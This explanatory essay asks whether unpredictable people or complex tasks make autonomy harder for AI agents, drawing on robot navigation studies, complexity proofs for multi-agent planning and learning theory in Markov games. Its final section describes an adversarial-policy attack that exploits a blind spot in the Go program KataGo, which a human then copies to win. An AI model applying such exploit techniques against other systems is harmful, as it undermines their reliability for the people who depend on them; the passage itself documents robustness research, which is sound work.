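# Unpredictable people or complex tasks: which makes autonomy harder and riskier for AI agents?

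## What the question compares

An AI agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. It is autonomous when it works without "direct, real-time human intervention" (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*). Agents have taken over some jobs quickly but have struggled with others for decades, and researchers give two broad explanations. One is that the job has too many steps, too many kinds of situation, or too much that the machine cannot see. The other is that people nearby do things the machine cannot foresee. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of which jobs machines will take over next and where they will hurt someone.

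Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel eighty metres. It might cross a deserted yard behind a builder's merchant, with stacked pallets, loose cable, a puddle of unknown depth and a gate that is sometimes locked. Or it might cross a level, tidy town square full of people.

The yard is a case of task complexity, meaning how much a job demands when no one else acts in it: the number of steps, the variety of situations, the hidden facts, and the rules and documents to apply. The number of steps alone can make a job likely to fail. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes a six-step purchase, from finding a supplier to checking the delivery. If each step succeeds independently with probability δ and can't be retried, a job of k steps succeeds with probability δ^k. At δ = 0.9 the six-step purchase succeeds 53% of the time, and at 0.8 only 26%. This calculation is the same whether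 or not another person is involved.

The square is an example of interactive unpredictability, which is uncertainty that comes from other people or agents whose choices affect the result and who may respond to what the machine does. The yard involves uncertainty too, because nobody has measured the puddle. The two cases differ in where the uncertainty comes from.

### Three ways in which people are unpredictable

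A robot can treat some of what people do as random variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller choosing between three bridges. One is safe, one lies under a cliff that sheds rocks, and one is full of cobras. After watching for a while, the traveller might put the risk at 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras, and choose accordingly. Although the cobras are alive, they are not trying to influence the choice, so the traveller can estimate their risk by counting, as with the rocks. A robot can treat shoppers who ignore it the same way. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, formally treats agents that do not act strategically as part of "nature".

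People also hide what they know and want, often without meaning to. The woman walking towards the robot knows she is about to turn left into the bakery. The customer wants the parcel left with a neighbour but has not mentioned it. These facts are hidden, like the depth of the puddle, but the robot might learn them by asking the person, whose answer might be wrong or dishonest.

Interactive unpredictability also includes adaptation, in which others change their behaviour in response to the machine. In the encyclopedia's example, the traveller becomes a fugitive, with an armed pursuer waiting across the river. Choosing the safe bridge is now a mistake because the pursuer expects it, but she can also foresee that the fugitive will realise this, and so on without end. Past frequencies can no longer determine which bridge to take. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that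 the agent stops asking what is likely to happen and asks how to respond to people who hold beliefs about what it will do. In the square, the group of teenagers adapts by standing in front of the robot after discovering that this makes it halt.

Adaptation can also make the job easier. Most pedestrians step aside, so a robot can look competent because people are avoiding it. In *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis (2024) looked through videos of earlier experiments and noticed that people often moved out of the way of slow robots that did little to avoid anybody. They also cite a simulation in which a "blind" robot driving in a straight line beat state-of-the-art methods, and they attribute this result to assumptions such as overly submissive simulated people.

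### Hard is not the same as dangerous

Difficulty is how often a system fails at a job, or how long it took before machines could do the job unaided. Safety risk is how often failures cause harm, weighted by how severe the harm is. Suppose the robot gets stuck on 30 of every 100 trips across the yard, and each failure only makes a parcel late. In the square, suppose it fails on one trip in 1,000, but one in ten of those failures knocks over an elderly person and breaks their hip. By failure rate the yard is 300 times harder, but the square has the greater safety risk.

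The reverse can happen too. A robot that stops in any crowd has great difficulty in the square but is nearly harmless there, while the yard becomes dangerous if one of the pallets holds gas cylinders. Many published tests don't clearly separate difficulty from risk. A common score in robot navigation, which Stratton and colleagues also use, is the share of trials in which the robot reaches its goal without a collision, so a robot that never arrives and a robot that hits a child both count as unsuccessful. They report time to goal and the closest approach to another person separately, which partly distinguishes the two failures.

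### The case that people are the harder part

The best-known version of this view comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. The stable-world principle, as Gigerenzer (2023) states it in *Psychological AI*, holds that complex algorithms work best when a problem is clearly defined, is stable over time and comes with "large amounts of data". The principle draws on a distinction from decision theory. In a "small world", one can list every future state and every consequence; if the probabilities are also known, the situation is one of risk, like a lottery. In a "large world", the list is incomplete or keeps changing, and no meaningful probabilities can be attached to it. Gigerenzer counts chess and Go as stable problems, and reoffending, romance and "human behavior in general" as unstable ones. He puts it more bluntly in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, where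 his example of an unstable situation is one in which "human behavior is involved".

His main evidence is Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu-related doctor visits from search queries. Google's engineers narrowed 50 million queries to 45 variables. When swine flu arrived out of season in 2009, the system's estimates were too low for months. The engineers expanded it to about 160 variables, and its estimates were then too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A simple rule that predicted each week would be like the last had an average error of 9% between 2007 and 2015, compared with 20% for Google's system.

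This is good evidence about instability but rather weak evidence about people, because the forecast was upset by a virus, which does not respond to forecasts. Gigerenzer classes chess as stable because its rules never change, even though an opponent answers every move. Taken literally, then, the principle separates fixed rules from changing ones, and people matter to it because they so often cause the changes. It also concerns forecasting more than acting, and it has limits even in forecasting. In one later comparison that Gigerenzer reports, a neural network beat the simple rule once the forecast reached three to four weeks ahead.

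Gigerenzer draws a practical conclusion from this principle in an interview that Kanebridge News reprinted as *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*. He says that to get the most out of AI, we should make the world more predictable. Engineers do this when they build a structured setting, a place or activity where few things vary and the things present follow known rules, such as a fenced warehouse floor.

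Computer scientists have reached a similar view. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, as summarised in Alex's Notes under *Task Environments*, separates single-agent environments, such as a sudoku, from multi-agent ones, such as chess. An automated taxi should treat another car as an agent if the car's behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal whose achievement depends on what the taxi does. By that test, a merging car is an agent but a parked one is not. Poole and Mackworth go further in the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, where they call reasoning among other reasoning agents "much more difficult" than reasoning alone. Russell and Norvig do not rank the two. The number of agents is one of their seven dimensions, which also include whether the agent can see everything relevant and whether the world changes while it computes. The hardest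 case they describe is hard on all seven, and driving comes close to it.

### The case that the physical world is the harder part

In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. According to an essay in the Ars Electronica archive, the results were a shock because programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. The roboticist Hans Moravec generalized this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and the idea is now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers with comparative ease, but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was hard or even impossible. On this view, the pallets and the cable are the serious obstacle.

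Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for a very long time and on abstract thought only recently. Erdil (2024) adds, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution can only have tuned the brain's general design and its way of learning. That tuning should be best for skills that are both ancient and vital to survival, which means perception and movement, and machines should match those skills last. Erdil therefore expects mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated last. He notes that teachers and pharmacists, though they work in person, need no complex motor skills, and he expects large parts of senior management to be automated relatively early. Gigerenzer's principle implies the opposite about management, because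 a manager's day consists of dealing with other people.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a sample of all tasks, scored for how hard they are for humans and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for only one of the two. They ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs, so the tasks that remain are bound to look like a paradox. He adds that people cited computer vision as proof of the paradox until it improved abruptly around 2012. His objection weakens the paradox as a general law, but does less to weaken the narrower point that handling objects turned out to be far harder than early researchers assumed, whether or not other people are present.

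### The case that the contrast is badly drawn

A third group would not choose between unpredictable people and complex tasks. Stratton and colleagues define a dimension of complexity as any factor that makes an automated method perform worse, so crowd density and corridor width both count. Ding and Wang sort environments by how reliably they return a correct answer. A search engine that shuffles its results counts as less reliable whether a person, a program or a bad connection causes the shuffling.

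Treating people as part of the environment seems right for random variation and is at least defensible for hidden wishes, but it fails when people adapt to the agent. Poole and Mackworth's first edition says an agent may reasonably treat others as part of the environment if they will not change what they do because of its actions. Unlike rain, people can learn that a robot brakes early and change what they do. The more a job involves people who adapt in this way, the more the contrast between unpredictable people and complex tasks is worth keeping, which is why formal models of several agents keep it.

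### Confounders

A confounder is a third factor that varies along with the one under study and could explain the result instead. Four of them recur.

- **Automatic checking.** A chess program learns at once whether it has won. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning lags because nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Law also involves opponents and judges, so a study that finds AI weak at law could easily blame the people when the missing grader is at fault.
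- **The cost of a mistake.** An operator may keep a human attendant beside the robot in the square because one injury would be ruinous, even if the robot hardly ever errs. This matters most where "difficulty" means years until machines worked unaided. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago, as Narayanan notes, and the length of that wait cannot by itself separate technical failure from caution.
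- **Practice data.** Erdil treats the amount of training data as a separate cause of early automation. Gigerenzer's principle has "large amounts of data" built into its wording, so a success in a stable world may owe more to the data than to the stability.
- **Speed.** Russell and Norvig call an environment dynamic if it can change while the agent is still working out what to do. Pedestrians keep walking during the computation and pallets stay put. Falling rocks, however, are fast without being people, and a correspondent who replies by letter is a person without being fast.

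Task complexity can be mistaken for interactive unpredictability. If adding a customer to Ding and Wang's six-step purchase means three extra exchanges, each of which goes right nine times in ten, success falls from 53% to 39%. This drop would occur even if the customer were perfectly predictable, because the task is longer.

### What a fair test needs

The yard and the square are a vivid comparison but a poor experiment, because they differ in two ways at once. A fair test changes one factor and holds the other fixed, which takes four versions of the job: tidy and empty, cluttered and empty, tidy and crowded, and cluttered and crowded. The fourth is easy to leave out, but it is needed to show whether clutter and people make each other's effects worse. Suppose the robot fails on 2% of trips in the tidy, empty space, 10% with clutter alone and 8% with people alone. If the two effects simply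 added up, the failure rate with both would be 16%. If the actual rate is 40%, most of the trouble comes from the combination, and the question of which factor is worse has no single answer.

Stratton and colleagues come close to this design. They started with a simulated room ten metres square with 15 pedestrians, then varied one factor at a time: crowd density, the width of the space (from 4.5 metres down to 1.5), walking directions, and the mix of behaviours, from crowds in which everyone avoids collisions to crowds in which some people walk straight ahead or stand still. They tested eight navigation methods in 500 trials per condition, using the same random draws for each method. Performance fell most in denser crowds and narrower spaces. The mix of behaviours and the walking directions mattered less.

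That makes it hard to pick a simple winner, because the effects of people and place overlap. Extra people raise the density of the crowd, but they also take up floor space, as extra pallets would. The researchers varied the narrowness of the space only with pedestrians present. The simulated walkers also followed fixed rules of motion. They could swerve around the robot but could not learn its habits or deliberately block it, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of adaptation that most clearly distinguishes people from weather.

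A test could isolate that part. Replaying recorded pedestrians, who cannot react to the robot, leaves only their variety and their hidden destinations. Telling the robot those destinations leaves only the variety, and using live people for enough days that they learn the robot's habits brings adaptation back. The ranges of clutter and crowding should come from real yards and squares, because going from no clutter to impassable clutter will always look worse than going from ten pedestrians to twelve. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis et al., 2023) makes the related recommendation that experimenters note the important features of the environment and which of them can vary. Without that record, a reader cannot tell whether the range tested was harder for the people or for the pallets.

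## What proofs show about planning and learning alongside other agents

Theorists can add a second agent to a problem and change nothing else, which is hard to do in a real setting. Research on planning measures how much computation an agent needs when it already knows how the world behaves, while research on learning measures how much experience it needs to find that out. A second agent can make both planning and learning enormously harder, though often because of what that agent knows or hides rather than because it adapts.

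### Three models of planning

The simplest model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a list of possible states of the world, a list of actions, a table with the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward for each change of state. The agent always knows the current state. It acts for a fixed number of steps (the horizon) and tries to collect as much reward as it can on average. The delivery robot in the builder's yard fits this model if it can see everything that matters. The state is the robot's position and whether the gate is open or locked, and the table includes the one-in-twenty chance that a wheel slips.

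In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent does not see the state. It receives observations that depend on the state with known probabilities, and it chooses each action based on the sequence of all observations so far. The yard becomes a POMDP when the agent doesn't know the puddle's depth and has a depth sensor that is sometimes wrong.

A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has two or more agents that share one reward. Each agent receives its own observations and acts on those alone. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) gives robot soccer and power grid control as examples. Suppose two robots carry a long pallet across a yard, each with a depth sensor at its own end and no radio. If one rolls forward while the other stops, they drop the pallet.

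### How much computation each model needs

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. In planning, the problem is to decide whether any plan reaches a given average reward.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. If the power is three, doubling the length makes the work take eight times as long, which is usually manageable. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in an MDP is P-complete, meaning it is in P and is as hard as anything in P.

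PSPACE puts the same kind of limit on memory instead of time. A computer can try exponentially many possibilities by reusing the same memory for each one, so a PSPACE problem may take exponentially long to solve. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. This increase in difficulty comes from hidden facts, which are part of task complexity, and doesn't require a second agent.

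NEXP contains problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution may be exponentially long, so even writing it down can be infeasible. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning in a Dec-POMDP with only two agents is NEXP-complete if the horizon is shorter than the number of states, and at least as hard without that limit. With the limit, the problem stays NEXP-complete even when the two agents' combined observations would reveal the entire state, because the difficulty comes from how that information is divided between them.

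Only part of this ranking had been proved when Bernstein and colleagues wrote. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. But nobody had proved that PSPACE differs from P or from NEXP, so a POMDP could still have turned out to be as easy as an MDP or as hard as a Dec-POMDP, though few theorists expected it.

The ranking also compares problems whose descriptions are equally long, and an MDP's description lists every state separately. A yard with 40 objects, each of which may be present or missing, has 2^40 layouts, or about 1.1 trillion, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states can still be too slow to use. The theorems concern what happens in a world of a given size when two agents have to act on separate information, so they don't show that adding one agent makes planning harder than adding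 40 objects.

### Counting the plans

Suppose an agent has two actions and receives one of two observations after each. A three-step plan specifies an action for the start, one for each possible first observation, and one for each of the four possible sequences of two observations. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points and 2^7 = 128 plans. A pair of such agents has 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint plans. With four steps, each agent has 15 decision points and 32,768 plans, and the pair has about 1.07 billion joint plans.

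These totals are a poor argument against adding a partner. A pair planning three steps has only half as many plans as a single agent planning four, so by this count adding a partner increases the number of plans less than adding a step does. The difference between the two cases is that a single agent never has to compare whole plans. It can start from the last step, work out the best action for each situation it might then be in, and move backwards. From each situation, two actions and two observations lead to four new ones, so a three-step problem has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations, with two actions to evaluate in each.

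| | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, comparing whole plans | 128 | 32,768 |
| One agent, working backwards | 42 | 170 |
| Two agents who share every observation, working backwards | 1,092 | 17,476 |
| Two agents who share nothing, comparing whole plans | 16,384 | 1,073,741,824 |

Two agents with two actions and two observations each, who tell each other everything at once, are in effect one agent with four joint actions and four joint observations. Planning over the extra options takes more computation, but they can still use the shortcut available to a single agent, which agents who share nothing cannot. Better algorithms can discard many joint plans early, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* notes that an exact solution may still take double exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

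### Why a second observer removes the shortcut

The shortcut works because a single agent can compress everything it has seen into a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose the puddle is equally likely to be deep or shallow, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. After one "shallow" reading, the robot should be 80% confident that the puddle is shallow, and after two, 94%. If it reads "shallow", then "deep", then "shallow", its confidence should again be 80%. The robot can forget the sequence and keep only the number, because the same action is best after any two histories that lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left. Its choice after one history also doesn't restrict its choice after another.

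Neither holds for the two robots with the pallet. The left robot may be 94% sure that the puddle is shallow, but whether it should advance depends on whether the right robot will. That depends on the right robot's readings and its plan for responding to them, and a good plan for the right robot depends on what the left robot might have read. Neither robot holds a belief that covers both sets of readings. The left robot must also respond to its own readings in the same way whatever the right robot has seen, so a planner cannot choose actions for one combination of readings without affecting many others.

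Bernstein and colleagues proved their result by turning this predicament into a puzzle. The puzzle has a huge square board, a few types of tile, and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. Two agents each receive the address of a randomly chosen square, without knowing which square the other has, and must name a tile for it. They then repeat their addresses. They are penalised if they named different tiles for the same square, named tiles that break the rules on neighbouring squares, or misreport the digit of the address that the process secretly kept for checking. The agents name their tiles before anyone compares the addresses, so they cannot adjust their answers to fit.

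The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agree beforehand on a legal tiling of the whole board. A board about a million squares wide has more than a trillion squares, but it takes only 20 binary digits to specify, and by the formula in the proof the agents' job lasts only 84 steps. Theorists already knew that deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete. A planner that was fast for every pair of agents would also decide this quickly, which is impossible, so no such planner can exist.

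The difficulty in this proof comes from hidden information between teammates rather than from anyone behaving oddly. The two agents share a goal, settle their plan in advance and never depart from it, but neither has the other's observations. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that crowds or rivals make jobs hard. If one teammate already follows simple, known rules, the other's problem reduces to planning in a POMDP.

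The result also concerns worst cases and optimal plans. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes of shared task that fall between P and NEXP, and gave two algorithms that find the best plan for some useful classes in polynomial time. For a single agent, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that planning in a POMDP falls into a complexity class below PSPACE if the agent looks only for the best plan among those that can be written compactly.

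Communication does not always make planning tractable. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a tractable algorithm existed for agents that share what they know at every step, but when agents share it only every K steps, the size of the problem grew doubly exponentially with K. Goldman and Zilberstein found that allowing communication did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied, probably because agents must then also plan when a message is worth sending.

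### When a person is part of the environment

So far the agents have known all the probabilities, but usually they have to learn them. The standard model for learning alongside other agents is the Markov game, an MDP in which the next state and the rewards depend on the actions of two or more players, who may have different goals. They play many episodes of H steps each. A player's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

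A person with fixed habits adds nothing new to such a game if those habits depend only on what the robot can see. Suppose a woman stands in the bakery doorway that the robot has to pass. She steps back 70% of the time, and then the robot gets past with probability 0.95. Otherwise it gets past with probability 0.10. Overall it succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, so for planning purposes she is a gate that opens 69.5% of the time. In general, if ν(b|s) is the probability that the other person takes action b in state s, the robot faces an ordinary MDP in which

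P(s′|s, a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) · P(s′|s, a, b).

The robot can learn these combined probabilities by trying its actions and counting the outcomes, without modelling her reasons. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a learner with a fixed opponent as facing a fixed environment.

Even other agents that don't adapt can add a new difficulty, because their fixed habits may be hidden. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) studied an opponent who follows one unchanging rule that depends on everything earlier in the episode. They showed that such an opponent can imitate any POMDP by choosing each move with the probability that the POMDP would give to the next observation. Some POMDPs take exponentially many episodes to learn, so some opponents do too, even in a game with few states and actions where every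 move is visible.

Learning can also be this hard when the opponent has no memory. They also considered an opponent who has H simple policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode without revealing it, like a customer who arrives in one of twenty moods. The learner can again need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. Neither opponent reacts to how the learner played in earlier episodes, so these are single-agent problems in which the opponent is a hidden part of the environment. They can be as hard as any POMDP.

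### Predicting someone who is predicting back

Agents that adapt create a difficulty that hidden machinery does not. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young proved this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), using the game of matching pennies. Two players simultaneously turn a penny each to heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ.

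If the prize is one dollar and both players care only about money, they can predict each other and play well. Each does best by choosing heads half the time, and each knows the other will do so. Foster and Young then replaced the dollar with treats. A wins an ice cream cone if both choose heads and a milk shake if both choose tails, while B's possible prizes are a coke and a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

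Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending on heads. A predicts tails for day eleven and chooses tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, she foresees A's choice and plays heads, so A's prediction fails. Whenever a player's prediction leads to a definite choice, an opponent who predicts equally well makes that prediction wrong.

The players can avoid this only if at least one of them randomizes, and a rational player randomizes only when both options are equally attractive. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, she will randomize only if her tastes for cokes, chips and buying treats for A balance exactly at that probability. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, but the history of play allows only a finite number of predictions on any given day, so the chance of an exact match is zero.

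This argument assumes that the players ignore the future. Foster and Young's full theorem also covers players who look ahead, and its only assumption about how they learn is that they learn solely from each other's moves. It applies to two-player games that are close to zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss) and in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. If the players are perfectly rational and slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other. This means that the average squared error of the forecasts does not shrink to zero, so occasional mistakes would not count as a failure to learn. In the published abstract's words, predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

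Foster and Young discuss an exception, due to Kalai and Lehrer, in which players do learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some chance, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If each player assumes the other flips a biased coin, neither player's best replies will look like coin flips, so both start with theories that exclude the truth. Long-run averages can still settle down, so an analyst with a year of data might see steady frequencies that don't help either player predict the other's next move.

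The theorem also doesn't cover people who are less than perfectly rational, who may be easier to predict. It doesn't cover a narrow pavement either, where the robot and a pedestrian both want to pass and can settle on keeping left.

### Learning against an opponent who may do anything

A learner might do well without predicting anybody, and theorists measure how well it does by its regret. External regret is how much more the learner would have earned by using the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, in every episode against the same opponent behaviour. A "no-regret" algorithm makes the average regret per episode shrink towards zero. If total regret grows like √K over K episodes, average regret shrinks like 1/√K, so it is ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100.

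Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that this can take exponentially many episodes when the learner cannot see the opponent's moves. Their example works like a combination lock. At each of H steps, the learner is in one of two states and chooses between two actions. The correct action depends on the state it sees and one digit of a secret code, and one wrong action puts it on the losing path. The opponent rescrambles the state labels in every episode, so the losing path looks just like the winning one. The only useful information is the reward at the end, so the learner has to guess the whole code. Its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been roughly 2^H of them, which is about a million for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

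The opponent in this proof does not adapt either, since the code stays the same and the scrambling is random. Learning is slow because the opponent's hidden moves destroy the clues the learner could use to judge its progress.

Liu, Wang and Jin's example of the customer with twenty moods shows that seeing the opponent's moves is not enough. (In a November 2026 paper, Liu, Luo and colleagues say that theorists have settled external regret for visible moves, but they seem to mean guarantees against a weaker benchmark.) It does help if the opponent reveals her entire policy after each episode. Regret can then grow like √K, provided that either the learner competes only with policies that look at the current state or the opponent draws on few policies.

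Even then, the computation can be too slow. Liu, Wang and Jin proved that unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve low regret, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent's short list of policies. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Theorists think it very unlikely that randomized algorithms can solve them all quickly, but they can't rule it out until P versus NP is resolved. That question was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

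### Opponents who remember

External regret has a flaw when the other side adapts, because it ignores how they would have responded to different choices. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, mention a government that sets taxes while its citizens respond, for example by moving to a state with lower rates. Suppose the government has charged a high rate for years and many citizens have left. External regret measures how much better a lower rate would have performed with only the people who remained. The government would rather know how much better it would have done if it had charged the lower rate from the start and nobody had left. That difference is policy regret, which the paper studies in Markov games.

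One proof shows that against an opponent with unlimited memory, every learner can suffer policy regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The proof uses an opponent who remembers the learner's first policy. A simple case would be a wholesaler who decides on the first day whether a buying agent is trustworthy and never reconsiders. The agent might later work out what it should have done, but it couldn't change the wholesaler's decision. By contrast, a robot trying to open a locked gate can keep making fresh attempts.

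Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to prevent exponentially slow learning, because an opponent who ignores the past can still force it by changing policy arbitrarily from one episode to the next. If the opponent instead applies a fixed rule to the learner's recent policies, the learner could try every policy it has and keep the best. But with two actions, four states and ten steps, there are 2^40 simple policies, and in the worst case the learner has no alternative to trying them.

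When the opponent is also consistent, meaning that she responds similarly to similar behaviour, Nguyen-Tang and Arora give algorithms whose policy regret grows only like the square root of the number of episodes. So adaptation doesn't by itself prevent learning. A robot can learn to act well with a person who reacts to it in a steady, gradual way, but it may not be able to do so with someone who never reacts to it but has twenty hidden moods.

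### Guarantees that need no prediction

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can protect itself without knowing anything about its opponent. It picks the strategy whose worst possible result is best, known as a minimax strategy. In matching pennies for a dollar, that means choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, which breaks even on average against any opponent. The same protection exists in Foster and Young's version with treats, apart from a small allowance for the players' tastes, so neither player has to lose much even though neither can reliably predict the other. This is also why Go and two-player poker don't require a model of the particular opponent.

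Learning algorithms can approach this floor in long games too. Tian and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that works without seeing the opponent's moves. Its total shortfall from the minimax value over K episodes grows like K^(2/3). *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) improved the rate to √K. Over a million episodes, leaving out constants, that reduces the shortfall from 10,000 to 1,000. The result holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm and chooses its policy after seeing the learner's. However, the new algorithm needs exponential time and memory, so it is not yet practical.

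Their account of why the older methods fell short shows how a patient opponent can mislead a learner. Suppose the learner loses nothing in a certain state for 990,000 rounds, and then the opponent changes its behaviour so that the state carries a loss of one point in each of the last 10,000 rounds. A learner that averages all its experience will end up estimating the loss at no more than 0.01 points per round, when it is now 1. It could give recent rounds more weight, but then it would have fewer observations to average and would mistake noise for change.

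The minimax value is a modest target. Liu, Wang and Jin give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second half. Over 100 games, the minimax strategy of choosing at random breaks even, while always playing paper would have won 50 and drawn 50. In games with a single step, no-regret algorithms come close to the result of always playing the best single move, against any sequence of opponent moves, without forecasting the next one.

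Together, these results cover the four versions of a job needed for a fair comparison, with the number of steps as a proxy for task complexity.

| | Other player has fixed, visible habits | Other player may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Regret grows like √K | Regret grows like √K |
| H steps | Regret grows like √K | Low regret can take about 2^H episodes |

In this table, learning is exponentially hard only when the task is long and the person can behave arbitrarily. With only one of these difficulties, the task is still learnable. The bottom-right entry applies to the worst possible opponent and to a learner measured against the best policy in hindsight instead of the minimax value.

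The minimax guarantee is also much less useful when the other people are not opponents. If a delivery robot treats everyone in a square as a single adversary, the best outcome it can guarantee is delivering nothing, because a crowd that wanted to stop it could do so every time. To do better, the robot has to rely on a prediction that most people won't try to block it.

### Which settings resemble which theorem

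Two robots sharing a load without a radio are close to a Dec-POMDP. So is a support call in which the customer can see the lights on the router and the agent can see the account. τ²-bench, a customer-service test, models this kind of call as a Dec-POMDP. Real calls fit the model only loosely, because a caller can answer questions and nobody needs the perfect plan. The NEXP result explains why an agent cannot count on calculating the best way to divide such a job, but it doesn't imply that ordinary calls are hard.

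Shoppers who barely notice the robot resemble the woman in the bakery doorway. A customer with an unstated grievance is more like the opponent with several hidden policies. Asking the customer about the grievance changes the problem, much as revealing the opponent's policy does in Liu, Wang and Jin's theorem.

The teenagers who jump in front of the robot are playing something like matching pennies, since they try to block its route while it tries to avoid them. Choosing routes at random would guarantee the robot a minimum chance of getting through, though a low one if there are enough teenagers to cover every route. Liu, Luo and colleagues list auctions and the allocation of security patrols among the settings for their model. Patrols probably fit the zero-sum guarantee best, since an intruder's success is roughly the guard's loss. Policy regret is the better fit for taxes and marketplace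 fees, because the people affected move away or change their prices, and those who leave may not come back.

Driving is also on the list by Liu, Luo and colleagues, but the pessimistic theorems don't fit it well. Other drivers respond to an automated car, so they are not a fixed environment, but they have the same goal of avoiding a crash, and most of them react to similar manoeuvres in similar ways. They therefore resemble the consistent opponent that Nguyen-Tang and Arora showed to be learnable. However, that result bounds the total reward lost over many episodes of learning, and on a road some of those early losses would be collisions.

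## Games against rivals, with partners and alone

We can make the theorists' comparison using AI's past results in games. Games have fixed rules and a score, and mistakes in them do no harm, so two of the confounders, automatic checking and the harm a mistake does, hardly differ from one game to the next. The role of other people varies widely, since they can be rivals, bargaining partners or teammates, and some games involve nobody else.

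### Rivals in plain view

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and no program beat one of the world's strongest players until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human experts and then improved through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone, won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero used the same method to surpass the best chess programs.

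So the strongest players of both games had never practised against a person. The wait for Go was long mostly because of the number of positions, which is task complexity. An opponent's replies help create those positions, but the minimax guarantee means a program doesn't have to predict which reply a particular person will choose. The guarantee applies only to a program that has found the minimax strategy, though, and nobody has computed one for full-sized Go.

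### Opponents who search for weaknesses

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) exploited that gap in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They froze KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, and trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule about passing stopped that, so they trained another attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

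The attacker is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it, but people can copy its trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

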